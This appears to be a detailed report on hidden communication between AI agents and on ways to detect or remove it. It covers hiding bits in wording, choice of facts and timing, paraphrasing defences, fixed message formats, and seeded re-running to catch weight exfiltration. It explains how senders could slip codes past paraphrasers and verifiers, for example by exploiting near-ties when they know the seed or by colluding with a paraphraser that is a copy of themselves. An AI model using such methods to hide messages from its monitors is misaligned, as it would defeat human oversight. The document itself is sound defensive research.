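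The remaining freedom to choose words is concentrated in a minority of tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.015 bits, and a fifth had more than 0.97 bits. The high-entropy tokens were often words that link steps of reasoning, such as "however", "because" and "suppose". Word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas were almost fixed. A sender that wanted its text to look ordinary would therefore have to put most of a hidden message into the linking words.

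This also explains why narrow tasks leave less room for hidden information. *WaterMod* (2025) reports lower entropy for mathematics and code than for free continuation of a text, and *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports the same for translations and summaries. Much of what agents write is even narrower. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), structured tool requests made up between half and nearly all of the output in many settings. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) examined 500 records of coding agents and found that entropy was high while an agent reasoned and dropped sharply when it wrote the tool request.

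That drop probably makes tool requests look less able to hide information than they are. Grotov and Malykh measured each request given the reasoning before it, and by then the agent had already decided what to ask for. An inspector who sees only the request doesn't know what else the agent might have decided. To measure how much a request can hide, a researcher would have to give the agent the same task many times and have it redo both the reasoning and the request each time. The same caution applies to any message that a model writes after reasoning in private.

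How much an agent can hide also depends on its situation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, found that entropy often fell after a tool returned its results. But Yang and colleagues found that unexpected feedback, such as an event that disrupted the agent's plan, raised the branching factor. An inspector who measures only routine traffic could therefore underestimate how much an agent can hide after an accomplice sends it an unexpected message.

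### Where the choices are

A sender can make its choices at several layers of a message, and a rule that messages must be text affects them very unevenly.

Spelling and layout are the most superficial places to hide information. An agent can encode it by choosing between "15 October" and "October 15", or between one space and two after a full stop. It can also use characters that a reader can't tell apart. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) cites methods from 2012 and 2016 that mark text with different space characters and look-alike letters. A legibility requirement could reasonably forbid characters that people can't see or distinguish, but choices in dates and punctuation would be harder to forbid because both versions are readable.

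Wording can carry much more hidden information. Compression gives a rough estimate of how much of a text's information is in its wording. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues found that when Opus rewrote its mathematics answers as briefly as it could while keeping enough to infer the result, the compressed size fell from 7.3% of the original to 3.9%. So nearly half of the information had been in phrasing and steps that a reader could do without. A text-only rule wouldn't restrict these choices, since every version is plain English.

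The order of points can carry a little more hidden information. An agent with five independent things to report can arrange them in 120 ways, which gives it at most log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, if every order would look equally natural. Ten points allow 21.8 bits. In practice most reports have a usual order, and a sender that departs from it too often will attract suspicion. *Semantic Differentiation* warns that entropy measured one token at a time misses choices made over whole sentences. Those choices count toward the message's total, but an inspector checking word by word for synonyms could easily overlook them.

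Information hidden in the choice of which true facts to mention is harder to remove, because changing that choice changes the meaning of the message. The buying agent might mention the driver's name, the number of pallets or the weather on the route. If there are ten optional facts, each as likely to appear as not, the choice can carry 10 bits. An inspector could reword every sentence and leave those bits intact, and could delete a fact only by deciding that the receiver doesn't need it. Agents can hide information in the same way by choosing which actions to request. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) found that agents' entropy tends to peak where they begin a new action and to fall as they complete it, so much of their freedom is in choosing what to do next.

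An agent can also hide information in when it sends a message and whether it sends one at all. If it can send a report in any second of a given minute, its choice of second can carry up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9, bits, even if the report is always the same. If it can choose each hour whether to file an update, those choices can carry up to 24 bits a day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues assume that their attacker can't use timing, so their ceiling doesn't count these bits. In the worked example, they would add to the 150.

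A rule that required only readable text would therefore address only part of the most superficial layer. A stricter rule could also prescribe the wording and order, though this would reduce flexibility. Controlling the choice of facts would mean deciding what agents are allowed to talk about. No rule about the form of the text would control timing, so the operator would have to handle that in the software that delivers messages, for example by releasing them at fixed intervals.

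### What the sender and receiver must share

To hide information in their choice of words, two agents need a shared convention that links visible choices to hidden meanings, and the inspector must not have it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues define the sender and receiver as sharing a secret key and each keeping a state, in effect a record of where they are in the exchange. They deliberately make these assumptions generous to the attacker so that their limits hold against the best-equipped one.

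To get near the ceiling, a sender needs a receiver that can reconstruct its probabilities. Ordinary compression with language models shows how closely the two sides must match. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), the receiver can restore a text only if both sides use the same model, the same division into tokens and the same settings, and treat earlier text in the same way. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues warn that even then, small numerical differences between machines can build up until decoding fails. Matching is harder still for two agents, because each one's probabilities normally depend on instructions and private notes that the other can't see.

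Simpler conventions require the agents to share much less. The two Thursday sentences would work between any two models if someone had told both agents what the sentences mean, but such a convention carries only one bit. In general, agents that have less in common can hide less.

This limits the threat between unrelated agents. Suppose a buyer's agent and a freight company's agent meet for the first time to negotiate a price. They share no secret key, probably run on different models, and certainly have different instructions. They could agree on a code, but only in messages that the inspector reads. Cryptographers have designed public-key versions of steganography that don't require a shared secret, but the receiver still has to know which method the sender is using. If both agents had learned a convention from a public document, the inspector could read that document too.

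The protection is weaker than it looks because two unconnected firms may rent the same commercial model. Copies of one model tend to respond to the same situation in similar ways, so they might settle on the same simple convention without discussing it. Their different instructions would still make it difficult to get near the ceiling on hidden information.

The conditions are much easier to meet inside one company. Agents on the same team often run on the same model, take instructions from the same people and write to a shared memory, where one could leave a key or a code for another. They may also work together for months, long enough for even a very slow channel to be useful. A regulator could ask operators to record which model each agent runs, who writes its instructions and which files it can read, and use these records to decide which pairs of agents to inspect most closely.

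## Rewriting messages and fixing their format

An inspector can destroy a hidden message without finding it by rewording the text that contains it. Wartime censors sometimes reworded cables in case the original phrasing was a code, and a program can do the same to every message between two agents. A regulator could also require a fixed format that leaves agents little choice of wording in which to hide a message.

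### How a paraphraser works

A paraphraser takes the inspector's place between sender and receiver, and handles each message in four steps:

1. The software that delivers messages holds the buying agent's message before the scheduling agent can see it.
2. A language model writes the message again in new words, under instructions to keep the facts and discard the original phrasing and layout.
3. A second program compares the two versions. It can check mechanically that every name and figure is still there, and a model can judge whether the claims still match. If they don't, the paraphraser tries again or a person looks at the message.
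4. The software forwards the new version and stores the original for the inspector.

Rewriting might turn both Thursday sentences into "Delivery is set for Thursday, according to the supplier." The scheduling agent would then learn the delivery day, but not which sentence the buying agent chose.

The instructions in step 2 can be mild or severe. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tried two versions. One told the model to keep the meaning. The other also showed it the question the text was answering and told it to keep only what was relevant to it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a model can do out of sight, describes an even stronger version. If a text contains a 20-digit number that the context doesn't explain, the paraphraser could replace it with a random one.

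The stored original matters because a model sometimes includes true information that it didn't need to, and a paraphraser may cut it. An inspector who read only the rewritten messages would then miss it.

### What rewriting can remove in theory

A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on what gets through. Call the hidden message M, the sender's text X and the rewritten text Y. The mutual information I(M; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about M on average. If the paraphraser knows nothing about M except what is in X, then

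I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

So rewriting can't add information about the hidden message, whatever method the paraphraser uses.

A tighter limit applies to an ideal paraphraser, which extracts the meaning S from the sender's text and writes Y from S alone. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; S) ≤ H(S)

where H(S) is the entropy of the meaning. As before, only the entropy left once the facts are fixed counts. For an honest buying agent that can say only which day the supplier confirmed, that is zero, and the ideal paraphraser removes everything.

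But the more faithful the paraphraser is, the more reliably it passes on information that the agent hides in its choice of which optional facts to mention. An ideal paraphraser forwards all of it, because leaving out the driver's name, for example, would change the message's meaning. Roger and Greenblatt's second set of instructions could remove some of this information by cutting whatever the receiver doesn't need, but the paraphraser would then be changing the message's content.

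The theorem's measure of information also includes information that a reader can't use. In this sense, an encrypted text contains its message even for someone without the key. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that processing a text can increase its usable information. A paraphraser could therefore help a receiver by spelling out an obscure hint that the receiver would otherwise have missed.

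Real paraphrasers fall short of the ideal because they work from the sender's words, and some of those words and layout habits survive in the new version. Experiments are needed to measure how many.

### How much gets through

Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to hide information in text as well as they could, and then measured how much of it survived paraphrasing. For each of 256 general requests and 254 mathematics problems, a program wrote an answer with a random string of bits hidden in it. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. Most of the hiding programs used GPT-4, a stronger model, because they wanted the paraphraser to be too weak to read the hidden text.

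There were six methods for hiding information. In one, the answer began with an age from 0 to 63, which carries 6 bits. Another used the choice among 16 opening phrases, and a third used invented acronyms to encode 30 bits. Two more adapted watermarks, which slightly shift a model's choice of words. In the last, the model devised its own scheme.

Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 hidden bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 300-token message of roughly 1.2 kilobytes could carry fewer than 4 hidden bits, and a sender would need about 36 messages to send a 128-bit key. Without a paraphraser, the same key fitted into a single message in the earlier worked example.

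The 3-bit figure describes six methods from 2023 and, unlike entropy, isn't an upper limit. Roger and Greenblatt left out senders that search for a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, reasoning that a developer could train the paraphraser after finalizing the sender.

The acronyms show how a large hidden payload can leak information even if the paraphraser rarely misses it. Suppose the receiver and the paraphraser each notice the acronym 90% of the time, independently of each other. The receiver then notices it and the paraphraser misses it 9% of the time, so a 30-bit payload leaks an average of 2.7 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt had another model penalize answers that looked suspicious, which caught the crude version. A sender that first screened out its own suspicious answers still got an average of 2 bits through.

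Anwar and colleagues got much less reassuring results from a test with invented loan applications. The correct decision was always "accept" for English applicants and "reject" for Welsh ones, and the applicants' finances alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarize each application with a mark that revealed the applicant's nationality, and to make the decision from the summary. They did this for six different marks. With the original summaries, the model was right every time.

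They then put 1,000 summaries for each mark through two paraphrasers, which were the same model with different instructions. The light one had to keep every detail and standardize the style. The heavy one had to disrupt any formatting, word choice or sentence structure that might carry a code.

| Mark that gave away the nationality | Correct decisions after light rewriting | Correct decisions after heavy rewriting |
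|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or one that raised invented risks | 100% | 95% |
| Same facts read favorably or unfavorably | 100% | 100% |

The last two marks are choices of content, and both paraphrasers left them almost unchanged, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, the light paraphraser did not change the capital letters in headings. Its instructions came from a prompt meant for mathematical reasoning, and 46–74% of the word pairs in its versions came from the originals.

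The mark may survive rewriting even when the score in the table is low. A receiver that is right 38% of the time on a yes-or-no question could reverse its answers and be right 62% of the time. Anwar and colleagues also trained their receiver only on original summaries. A receiver trained on rewritten summaries might well do better, so the table may understate how much information a determined pair of agents could get past the rewriting.

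A sender can use even an unreliable mark by repeating it. If a two-way choice reaches the receiver correctly 84% of the time, and errors are equally likely for either value, each message carries about 0.37 bits. With an error-correcting code, the sender could pass a 128-bit key in roughly 350 messages.

The two experiments are more consistent than they seem. Each of Anwar and colleagues' marks carried one bit per summary, and Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser often left up to 2 bits of hidden information per answer. Rewriting can make leaking a large secret very slow, but it can't reliably stop a single "go" or "wait". Anwar and colleagues add that they planted their marks deliberately, and that codes a model developed during training might be less regular and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also give a sender unusual room to slant the text.

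### Rewriting as a test

Developers also use paraphrasing to find out whether a model depends on hidden information. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 this way. Anthropic paraphrased the model's written reasoning, then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the original text and another on the paraphrases. If both copies perform equally well, the original wording probably didn't contain hidden information that the model relied on.

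Both possible results of the loan experiment are ambiguous. If the copies perform equally, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, it may have lost a code, or the paraphraser may have damaged the reasoning. A regulator who rewrote a company's messages and watched for a drop in performance would have the same difficulty interpreting the result.

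The test can still detect some codes. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a measure called "paraphrasability" was negative at every setting tried for a model trained to encode its reasoning. Failing the test is therefore a reason to investigate, even though passing it is little evidence that a model isn't using a code.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a small paraphraser to expose a code. A model tracking a series of coin flips had learned to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The researchers rewarded the paraphraser when an outside model could use the rewritten text as well as the original model could, and penalized it for changing the original model's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the outside model's disadvantage. Translating a code this way gives an inspector evidence that scrambling would destroy.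 But the training needed a task with known answers, so someone has to guess beforehand what the hidden information is about.

### What rewriting costs

The heavy paraphraser removed more of the marks but also changed the facts more often. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 pairs of summaries for each mark. The model judged that light rewriting preserved the facts in 97% of pairs and heavy rewriting in 84%. "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", and "12 years" became "a decade and a half". In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, which multiplied the applicant's expenses by twelve. A program that checked only whether the figures matched would have missed this error.

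These errors could favor one side. In 2,000 summaries with no hidden mark, heavy rewriting replaced some of the bad news with vague wording. A model that read the rewritten versions rejected 59% of the applicants it should have rejected, down from 67%, and accepted 74% of those it should have accepted, up from 71%.

Paraphrasing harms some kinds of text more than others. Roger and Greenblatt found that it lowered the quality of answers to general requests by 8% but hardly affected answers to mathematics problems. They expect little loss in planning or programming, and more where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

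Repeated rewriting also tends to remove expressions of uncertainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives an example from medical records in which "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". If five agents pass a report along a chain with a paraphraser at every link, the report is rewritten four times, and "probably Thursday" could easily reach the last agent as "Thursday".

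Expressions of doubt seem to help models reason as well as inform readers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* cites work in which rewording a model's reasoning moderately reduced its performance, partly because the rewording removed hedges. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained models on correct solutions that expressed no doubt. Qwen3-8B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from about five of the thirty problems to one. The experiment changed training data rather than paraphrasing messages in use, so it mainly concerns companies that would train new agents on logs of rewritten messages.

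Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's answers would add 5% to the price and 50% to the delay, because the smaller model was much cheaper but only twice as fast. Both models are now obsolete, but the extra cost and delay still depend on how much cheaper and faster the paraphraser is than the sender.

Rewriting a single model's reasoning at every step takes far more computation, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes, because the model can't reuse its KV cache. The problem is smaller for messages between agents, since an agent that receives text has to process it anyway. But a company that saves time by passing one agent's cache to another, as DroidSpeak does, would lose that saving, because the cache was computed from the original wording and the receiver would have to compute a new one from the rewritten text.

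A company could save money by rewriting only some messages. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* explains why rewriting only part of a model's reasoning gives much weaker protection, and the same argument applies to messages between agents. Two agents could work out a plan in hidden messages that nobody rewrote, then state the result in plain words, which a paraphraser would preserve.

### Text that has to stay the same

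Some text can't be reworded without becoming useless. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of program code in which two steps could run in either order. The order might carry a hidden bit, but a weak paraphraser may not understand the program well enough to know whether swapping the steps would break it. Another example is a large prime number chosen for encryption. A paraphraser may suspect that the number hides information but be unable to produce another. They suggest restricting the sender, for instance by penalizing it for using a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library.

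The same remedy works for quotations and reference numbers. To quote a contract, an agent could send the document's name and the clause number, and the delivery software could insert the text from the inspector's copy. A 20-digit order number can carry up to 66 bits if the sender makes it up, but none if a separate ordering system issues it and the sender cannot choose which number to use.

Digital signatures are harder to accommodate. A signature proves that a message hasn't changed since the sender signed it, so verification fails if a paraphraser alters a single character. The inspector could verify the original signature and then sign the new version itself. The receiver would then have proof of what the inspector wrote, but in a dispute it would need the stored original to show what the supplier's agent had agreed to. Exempting signatures from inspection is also risky, because in some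 signature schemes the sender picks a random number and can choose one that carries a hidden message.

### Fixed formats

A canonical form avoids most of these problems by allowing only one way to write each permitted meaning. It combines a controlled vocabulary, which determines whether an agent writes "confirmed", "agreed" or "OK", with fixed fields, which determine where each item goes, and a sorting rule, which determines the order of a list. An agent that has to sort its deliveries by order number, for example, cannot hide information in their sequence.

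Structured data isn't automatically canonical. In JSON, a common format for named fields, a sender can put the fields in any order, add spaces between them, and write the same number as 19.5 or 19.50. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published in 2020, fixes these choices so that two computers produce exactly the same characters from the same data. Its designers wanted signatures to stay valid when software rebuilds a message, so it also solves the signature problem described above.

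Ordinary software can enforce a canonical form by rejecting any message that breaks its rules. The check is nearly instant and always gives the same result for the same message. It also doesn't need a language model, so a sender can't get past it by putting instructions to the inspector in the message.

Existing standards for agents' messages fix only part of the format. In 2002, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) standardized 22 message types, including "request", "propose", "agree" and "refuse", so the choice of type can carry at most 4.5 bits of information. But a FIPA message also has a content field, and agents may choose what language to write it in. In 2025, the standards body Ecma International published its Natural Language Interaction Protocol, which is meant for messages in ordinary language. Both standards help software route and log messages, but a regulator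 who required either one would leave agents most of their room to hide information.

Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) consider tighter limits for privacy reasons in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*. They describe four levels of reply to a request, from most to least restricted: a bare yes or no, a yes with one condition, a yes with a limit taken from the agent's private information, and full disclosure of that information. The same restriction also limits hidden messages, since a bare yes or no carries at most 1 bit. They note that such a reply may not be enough for agents to coordinate, and their experiments don't establish which level works best.

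### A message that holds 13 bits

Suppose the buying agent may send the scheduling agent only a record with four fields. The first names one of 10 kinds of part. The second gives the delivery day, with 8 values: the seven days of the week and "unknown". The third gives one of 5 statuses, such as "confirmed" or "delayed", and the fourth names one of 20 suppliers. The number of possible messages is

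10 × 8 × 5 × 20 = 8,000

and log₂ 8,000 is just under 13. No message can carry more than 13 bits in total, and that includes the honest content. The 300-token message in the earlier example could hide 150.

Both Thursday sentences now become the same record, so the original trick no longer works. To send a 128-bit key, the agent would need at least 10 records and would have to use every field to encode the key, which would soon produce orders for unneeded parts from nonexistent suppliers. If it filled in three fields truthfully and could freely choose only the status, it would need 56 records. An inspector can calculate these limits from the list of permitted values without knowing anything about the model that wrote the message.

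The limit applies to each record, so an agent that can send unlimited records can still build up a long message. The operator could allow one record per order and a correction only when something has changed. The calculation also excludes timing, as it does for free text.

Even if a canonical form defines every field, agents can still give a record a private meaning. They could agree that a delayed delivery of valves on Sunday means "stop cooperating with the audit". The format does limit how many such signals they can have, and the inspector can compare each record with the supplier's email.

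### What agents can no longer say

Agents using this format can send only those 8,000 messages. The buying agent can't report that the supplier will deliver on Thursday unless the port strike continues, or that half the valves will come on Thursday and the rest next week. It also can't say that the supplier's email looked forged. Companies often use language models because the models can handle cases that nobody listed in advance, but agents limited to this format can't describe those cases to each other.

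The designers can extend the format while adding only a few bits. A confidence field with four values adds 2 bits and lets the agent report "probably Thursday". A twenty-first supplier adds less than a tenth of a bit. But someone has to foresee each need, because letting the agents extend the format themselves would restore the freedom it was meant to remove.

A field for free-text remarks would undo most of the benefit of a fixed format, since a 300-token remark could hide 150 bits. The field is probably still worth having if agents use it rarely. If one record in fifty has a remark, the remarks add an average of 3 bits per record, and there are few enough of them for the operator to have a paraphraser or a person go through them. The rule should limit how often agents use the field, because otherwise they may start putting everything there.

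This suggests different rules for different work. Orders, payments and access requests have a limited set of meanings, so a regulator could require a canonical form for them without much loss. Agents that write software together or discuss a research result need language, so a regulator would have to choose between paraphrasing and some other form of inspection.

### A precedent in network security

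Network engineers met a similar problem in the 1990s. A program that monitors network traffic for attacks has to predict how the receiving computer will interpret that traffic, but computers varied in how they handled some unusual traffic. If a sender broke its data into overlapping fragments, one machine might keep the earlier copy of the overlap and another the later one. An attacker could therefore send fragments that the monitor assembled into something harmless but the target assembled into an attack.

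One remedy was the traffic normalizer, a device that rewrites packets so that only one interpretation remains. It reassembles fragments before passing them on, drops packets that break the rules, and clears unused header bits, which also removes a place to hide information. The firewall in the OpenBSD operating system has a "scrub" option that does some of this.

A normalizer can do this safely because published standards define the purpose of each part of a packet header. English has no such standard, so a paraphraser has to guess which features of a sentence matter. Normalizers also generally don't change the data inside a packet, so a sender can still hide information there. Free-text remarks are more like that data, while canonical records are more like the header. Normalization also has side effects. For example, changing a packet's time-to-live field can disrupt traceroute, a tool that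 uses the field to map the path packets take.

### Who runs the paraphraser

The data processing inequality limits how much information a sender can get through a paraphraser. But the paraphraser also chooses words, so a dishonest one could put its own hidden messages into every text it handles.

A company's cheapest paraphraser may be a model it already runs, perhaps the same one that powers the sender. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* warns that a weak paraphraser may miss important things, while a copy of the sender may share its aims and collude with it. If both copies learned a convention in training, the paraphraser could recognize and preserve it. The theorem would still hold, but the paraphraser would be treating the hidden message as part of the meaning.

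The loan experiment shows that marks can survive paraphrasing even when the paraphraser isn't colluding with the sender. Anwar and colleagues used the same model as the paraphraser and as the starting point for training the sender, but the paraphraser had never learned the marks. The marks survived either because the paraphraser changed too little of the text or because they were part of its meaning.

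Roger and Greenblatt preferred a weaker model for rewriting, since rewording a text is usually easier than writing it. In their mathematics test, GPT-4's answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers after GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded them. They warn that the rewritten text could lose too much if the strongest models become far more capable than any model that people trust not to hide information.

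A sender might also adapt to its paraphraser. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a model trained with a paraphraser in place may learn codes that survive it, and suggests deploying a paraphraser as different as possible from the one used in training. Even without such training, a sender with a copy of the paraphraser could try drafts until one came out with the intended wording. To prevent this, the paraphraser can make random choices that the sender can't predict. If the operator records the random seed, an inspector can later reproduce the rewriting and check that nobody interfered with it.

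A regulator that let companies run their own paraphrasers would have to check that the programs were on and working. It could compare stored originals with the messages that agents received. It could also plant its own marks, as both groups of researchers did, and measure how many bits came through. A statute could limit that number. The regulator should keep some of the marks secret, or companies will build paraphrasers that remove only the published ones.

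When the agents belong to different companies, neither company will want the other's program to reword its offers. If each company instead paraphrased the messages its own agent receives, the buyer and the freight company would hold different versions of the same promise, and their contract would have to specify which one is binding. An independent intermediary could send both companies the same version, but it would see both sides' prices. For the price and the delivery date, a canonical record is simpler, because each company can keep an identical copy without rewording.

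## Re-running the model to check what it sent

Paraphrasers and fixed formats change what agents write, but an inspector can also leave a message unchanged and check that the sender had almost no choice about its wording. Software picks each of a model's tokens using numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. An inspector with the model, its input and the seed can therefore work out what the model should have written.

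### How the check works

Both Thursday sentences begin "The supplier has confirmed", and the next word is either "delivery" or "Thursday". Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 50%. One common sampling method uses the seed to draw a number between 0 and 1, and picks "delivery" if the number is below 0.5 and "Thursday" otherwise. If the seed produces 0.31, the agent should write "delivery". If it writes "Thursday" to tell its partner to wait, the verifier will find a mismatch, even though both sentences are equally natural.

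Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues built their defense against the theft of model weights around this idea. It has five steps:

1. A trusted server logs every input and output, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks logged messages at random, so that an attacker can't predict which ones it will check.
3. It runs the input and the finished message through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position.
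4. It uses the seed to work out which token belonged at each position, and compares that with the token the agent sent.
5. People investigate when the differences exceed a set limit.

The verifier judges each token given the words the agent actually sent before it. If it wrote its own version of the message instead, one early difference would send the rest of the text in another direction. Reading the message also uses hardware more efficiently than writing a new one, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the gain is three to five times when texts are short.

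Re-running the model can detect some hidden signals that a faithful paraphraser would preserve. If tampered software makes an agent mention the driver's name as a signal, some of the agent's tokens will differ from those the model produces when re-run with the same seed. The check doesn't cover the timing of messages.

The seed has to come from someone the sender can't influence. Otherwise, an agent could try different seeds until one produced a draft that encoded its hidden message, and that draft would pass the check. Hiding one bit would take about two drafts, and hiding six would take about 64. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume a trusted source of random numbers and a limit on retries.

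### Why honest copies disagree

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

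Rounding usually doesn't change which word is chosen, but it can when the random number falls almost exactly on the boundary between two words. If the seed gives 0.49999, one machine may put the end of the range for "delivery" just above that number and another just below it, so the two produce different words even though neither has been tampered with. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier, and that where they differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

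The verifier has to tolerate these near-ties, and a dishonest sender can hide information in them. To set the tolerance, an operator runs the model on trusted machines and records how far its tokens differ from the seeded choice. Rinberg and colleagues score each token by how likely rounding errors were to produce it. If a token scores too low, they call it "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few candidates and "dangerous" otherwise.

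A looser tolerance causes fewer false alarms but leaves more room for hidden messages. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different types of GPU, normal variation for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grew wide enough to obscure small deviations. Re-running the model on the same equipment as the sender made those deviations detectable again.

### From 150 bits to 6

In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. If each of those positions allows two acceptable tokens, a 300-token message can hide

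300 × 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 6 bits

Re-running the model to check messages could reduce the amount of data hidden in each one from 150 bits to about 6. Sending a 128-bit key would then take 22 messages instead of one, and a million messages could carry about 750 kilobytes of hidden data instead of 19 megabytes.

Rinberg and colleagues warn that this is a simplified model. An attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties than usual, or steer the text toward them. Six bits are also enough to choose among 64 prearranged signals, such as "go" or "wait".

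### The 2025 study

The study's attacker controls the server that runs the model and can alter any outgoing message, while an accomplice outside can send any query. The study assumes that the verifier, the log and the random selection of messages can be trusted. The researchers tested four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They counted the tokens the verifier would accept at each position instead of simulating particular attacks, because that number limits any attack.

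For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the information capacity remained, so smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. But the comparison seems to be with an attacker who fills all outgoing traffic with stolen data and doesn't care how it looks. If so, and if a token can carry 16.6 bits, half a percent comes to about 25 bits in a 300-token message. That would be a sixfold reduction for a sender already limited to 150 bits by the need to write fluently. The researchers expect real leaks to be much smaller than their bound.

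Rinberg and colleagues give the false positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If the rate is per token, 1% would mean about three false flags in every honest 300-token message, and 0.01% would mean about one false flag in every 33 such messages.

Re-running the model takes modest compute because the verifier can check a sample of messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, checking 460 random ones gives a 99% chance of including at least one, however much traffic there is. Sampling works against weight theft, which takes a great many messages, but two agents may need only one altered message to coordinate. A verifier that checked 1% of traffic would miss that message 99 times in 100. An operator worried about single signals would have to check every message, and would also have to hold each one until it passed if it wanted people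 to be able to object before the receiver acted.

### Catching patient senders

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested monitoring over many messages. In honest runs, only 0.40–1.75% of tokens failed to match, but 41–87% of responses contained at least one mismatch. They then used the 2025 classifier from Rinberg and colleagues to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. Over 250 responses, the alarm flagged nearly every honest stream and missed every stream from a sender who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence across tokens, so this tests one simple way to use their classifier.

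Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead propose keeping a running score that starts at 1. The score rises if mismatches in places where the choice wasn't close occur more often than in honest traffic, and responses with few or no such mismatches can lower it. The alarm goes off at 200. An honest sender has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that score, or 1% after allowing for errors in calibration, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and equipment stay similar to those used for calibration, so the test might need recalibrating if an agent moved to a new kind of task.

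The table shows how often the method caught senders that hid information at different rates. For each setting, the streams are 1,000 reshufflings of one set of 250 test responses.

| Sender | Model | Hidden bits per 300 tokens | Streams caught within 250 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the seed | Qwen3-32B | 55 | 100% |
| Doesn't know the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 7.7 | 100% |
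| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 3.1 | 5.6% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.1 | 0% |

A sender that knows the seed can find the near-ties and change only those. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, such a sender could have hidden about 2,100 bits in the 250 responses, enough for 16 encryption keys, without triggering the alarm. Operators have a good reason to keep the seed away from software that might be compromised.

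### Getting rid of the tolerance

If rounding were fully predictable, the verifier could demand an exact match and the 6 bits would disappear. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that rounding is already predictable, given the right records. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the GPU model, exact weights, software versions, division of work among GPUs and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, so a verifier doesn't need to own the same hardware.

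Of the five records, only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment, and it is a single integer per step. But a compromised server could in principle set that number to determine the outcome of a near-tie, so a strict rule would have to require that the number be controlled as well as recorded.

Operators can also use software that always adds in the same order, though this slows at least some operations. *CoRun* (2026) reports that three common ones took 2.12 to 5.61 times as long, and proposes a faster method based on scheduling. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that gave identical results for one major type of calculation on three generations of GPU, which would help a verifier whose GPUs are older or newer than the sender's.

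### Models trained to hide information

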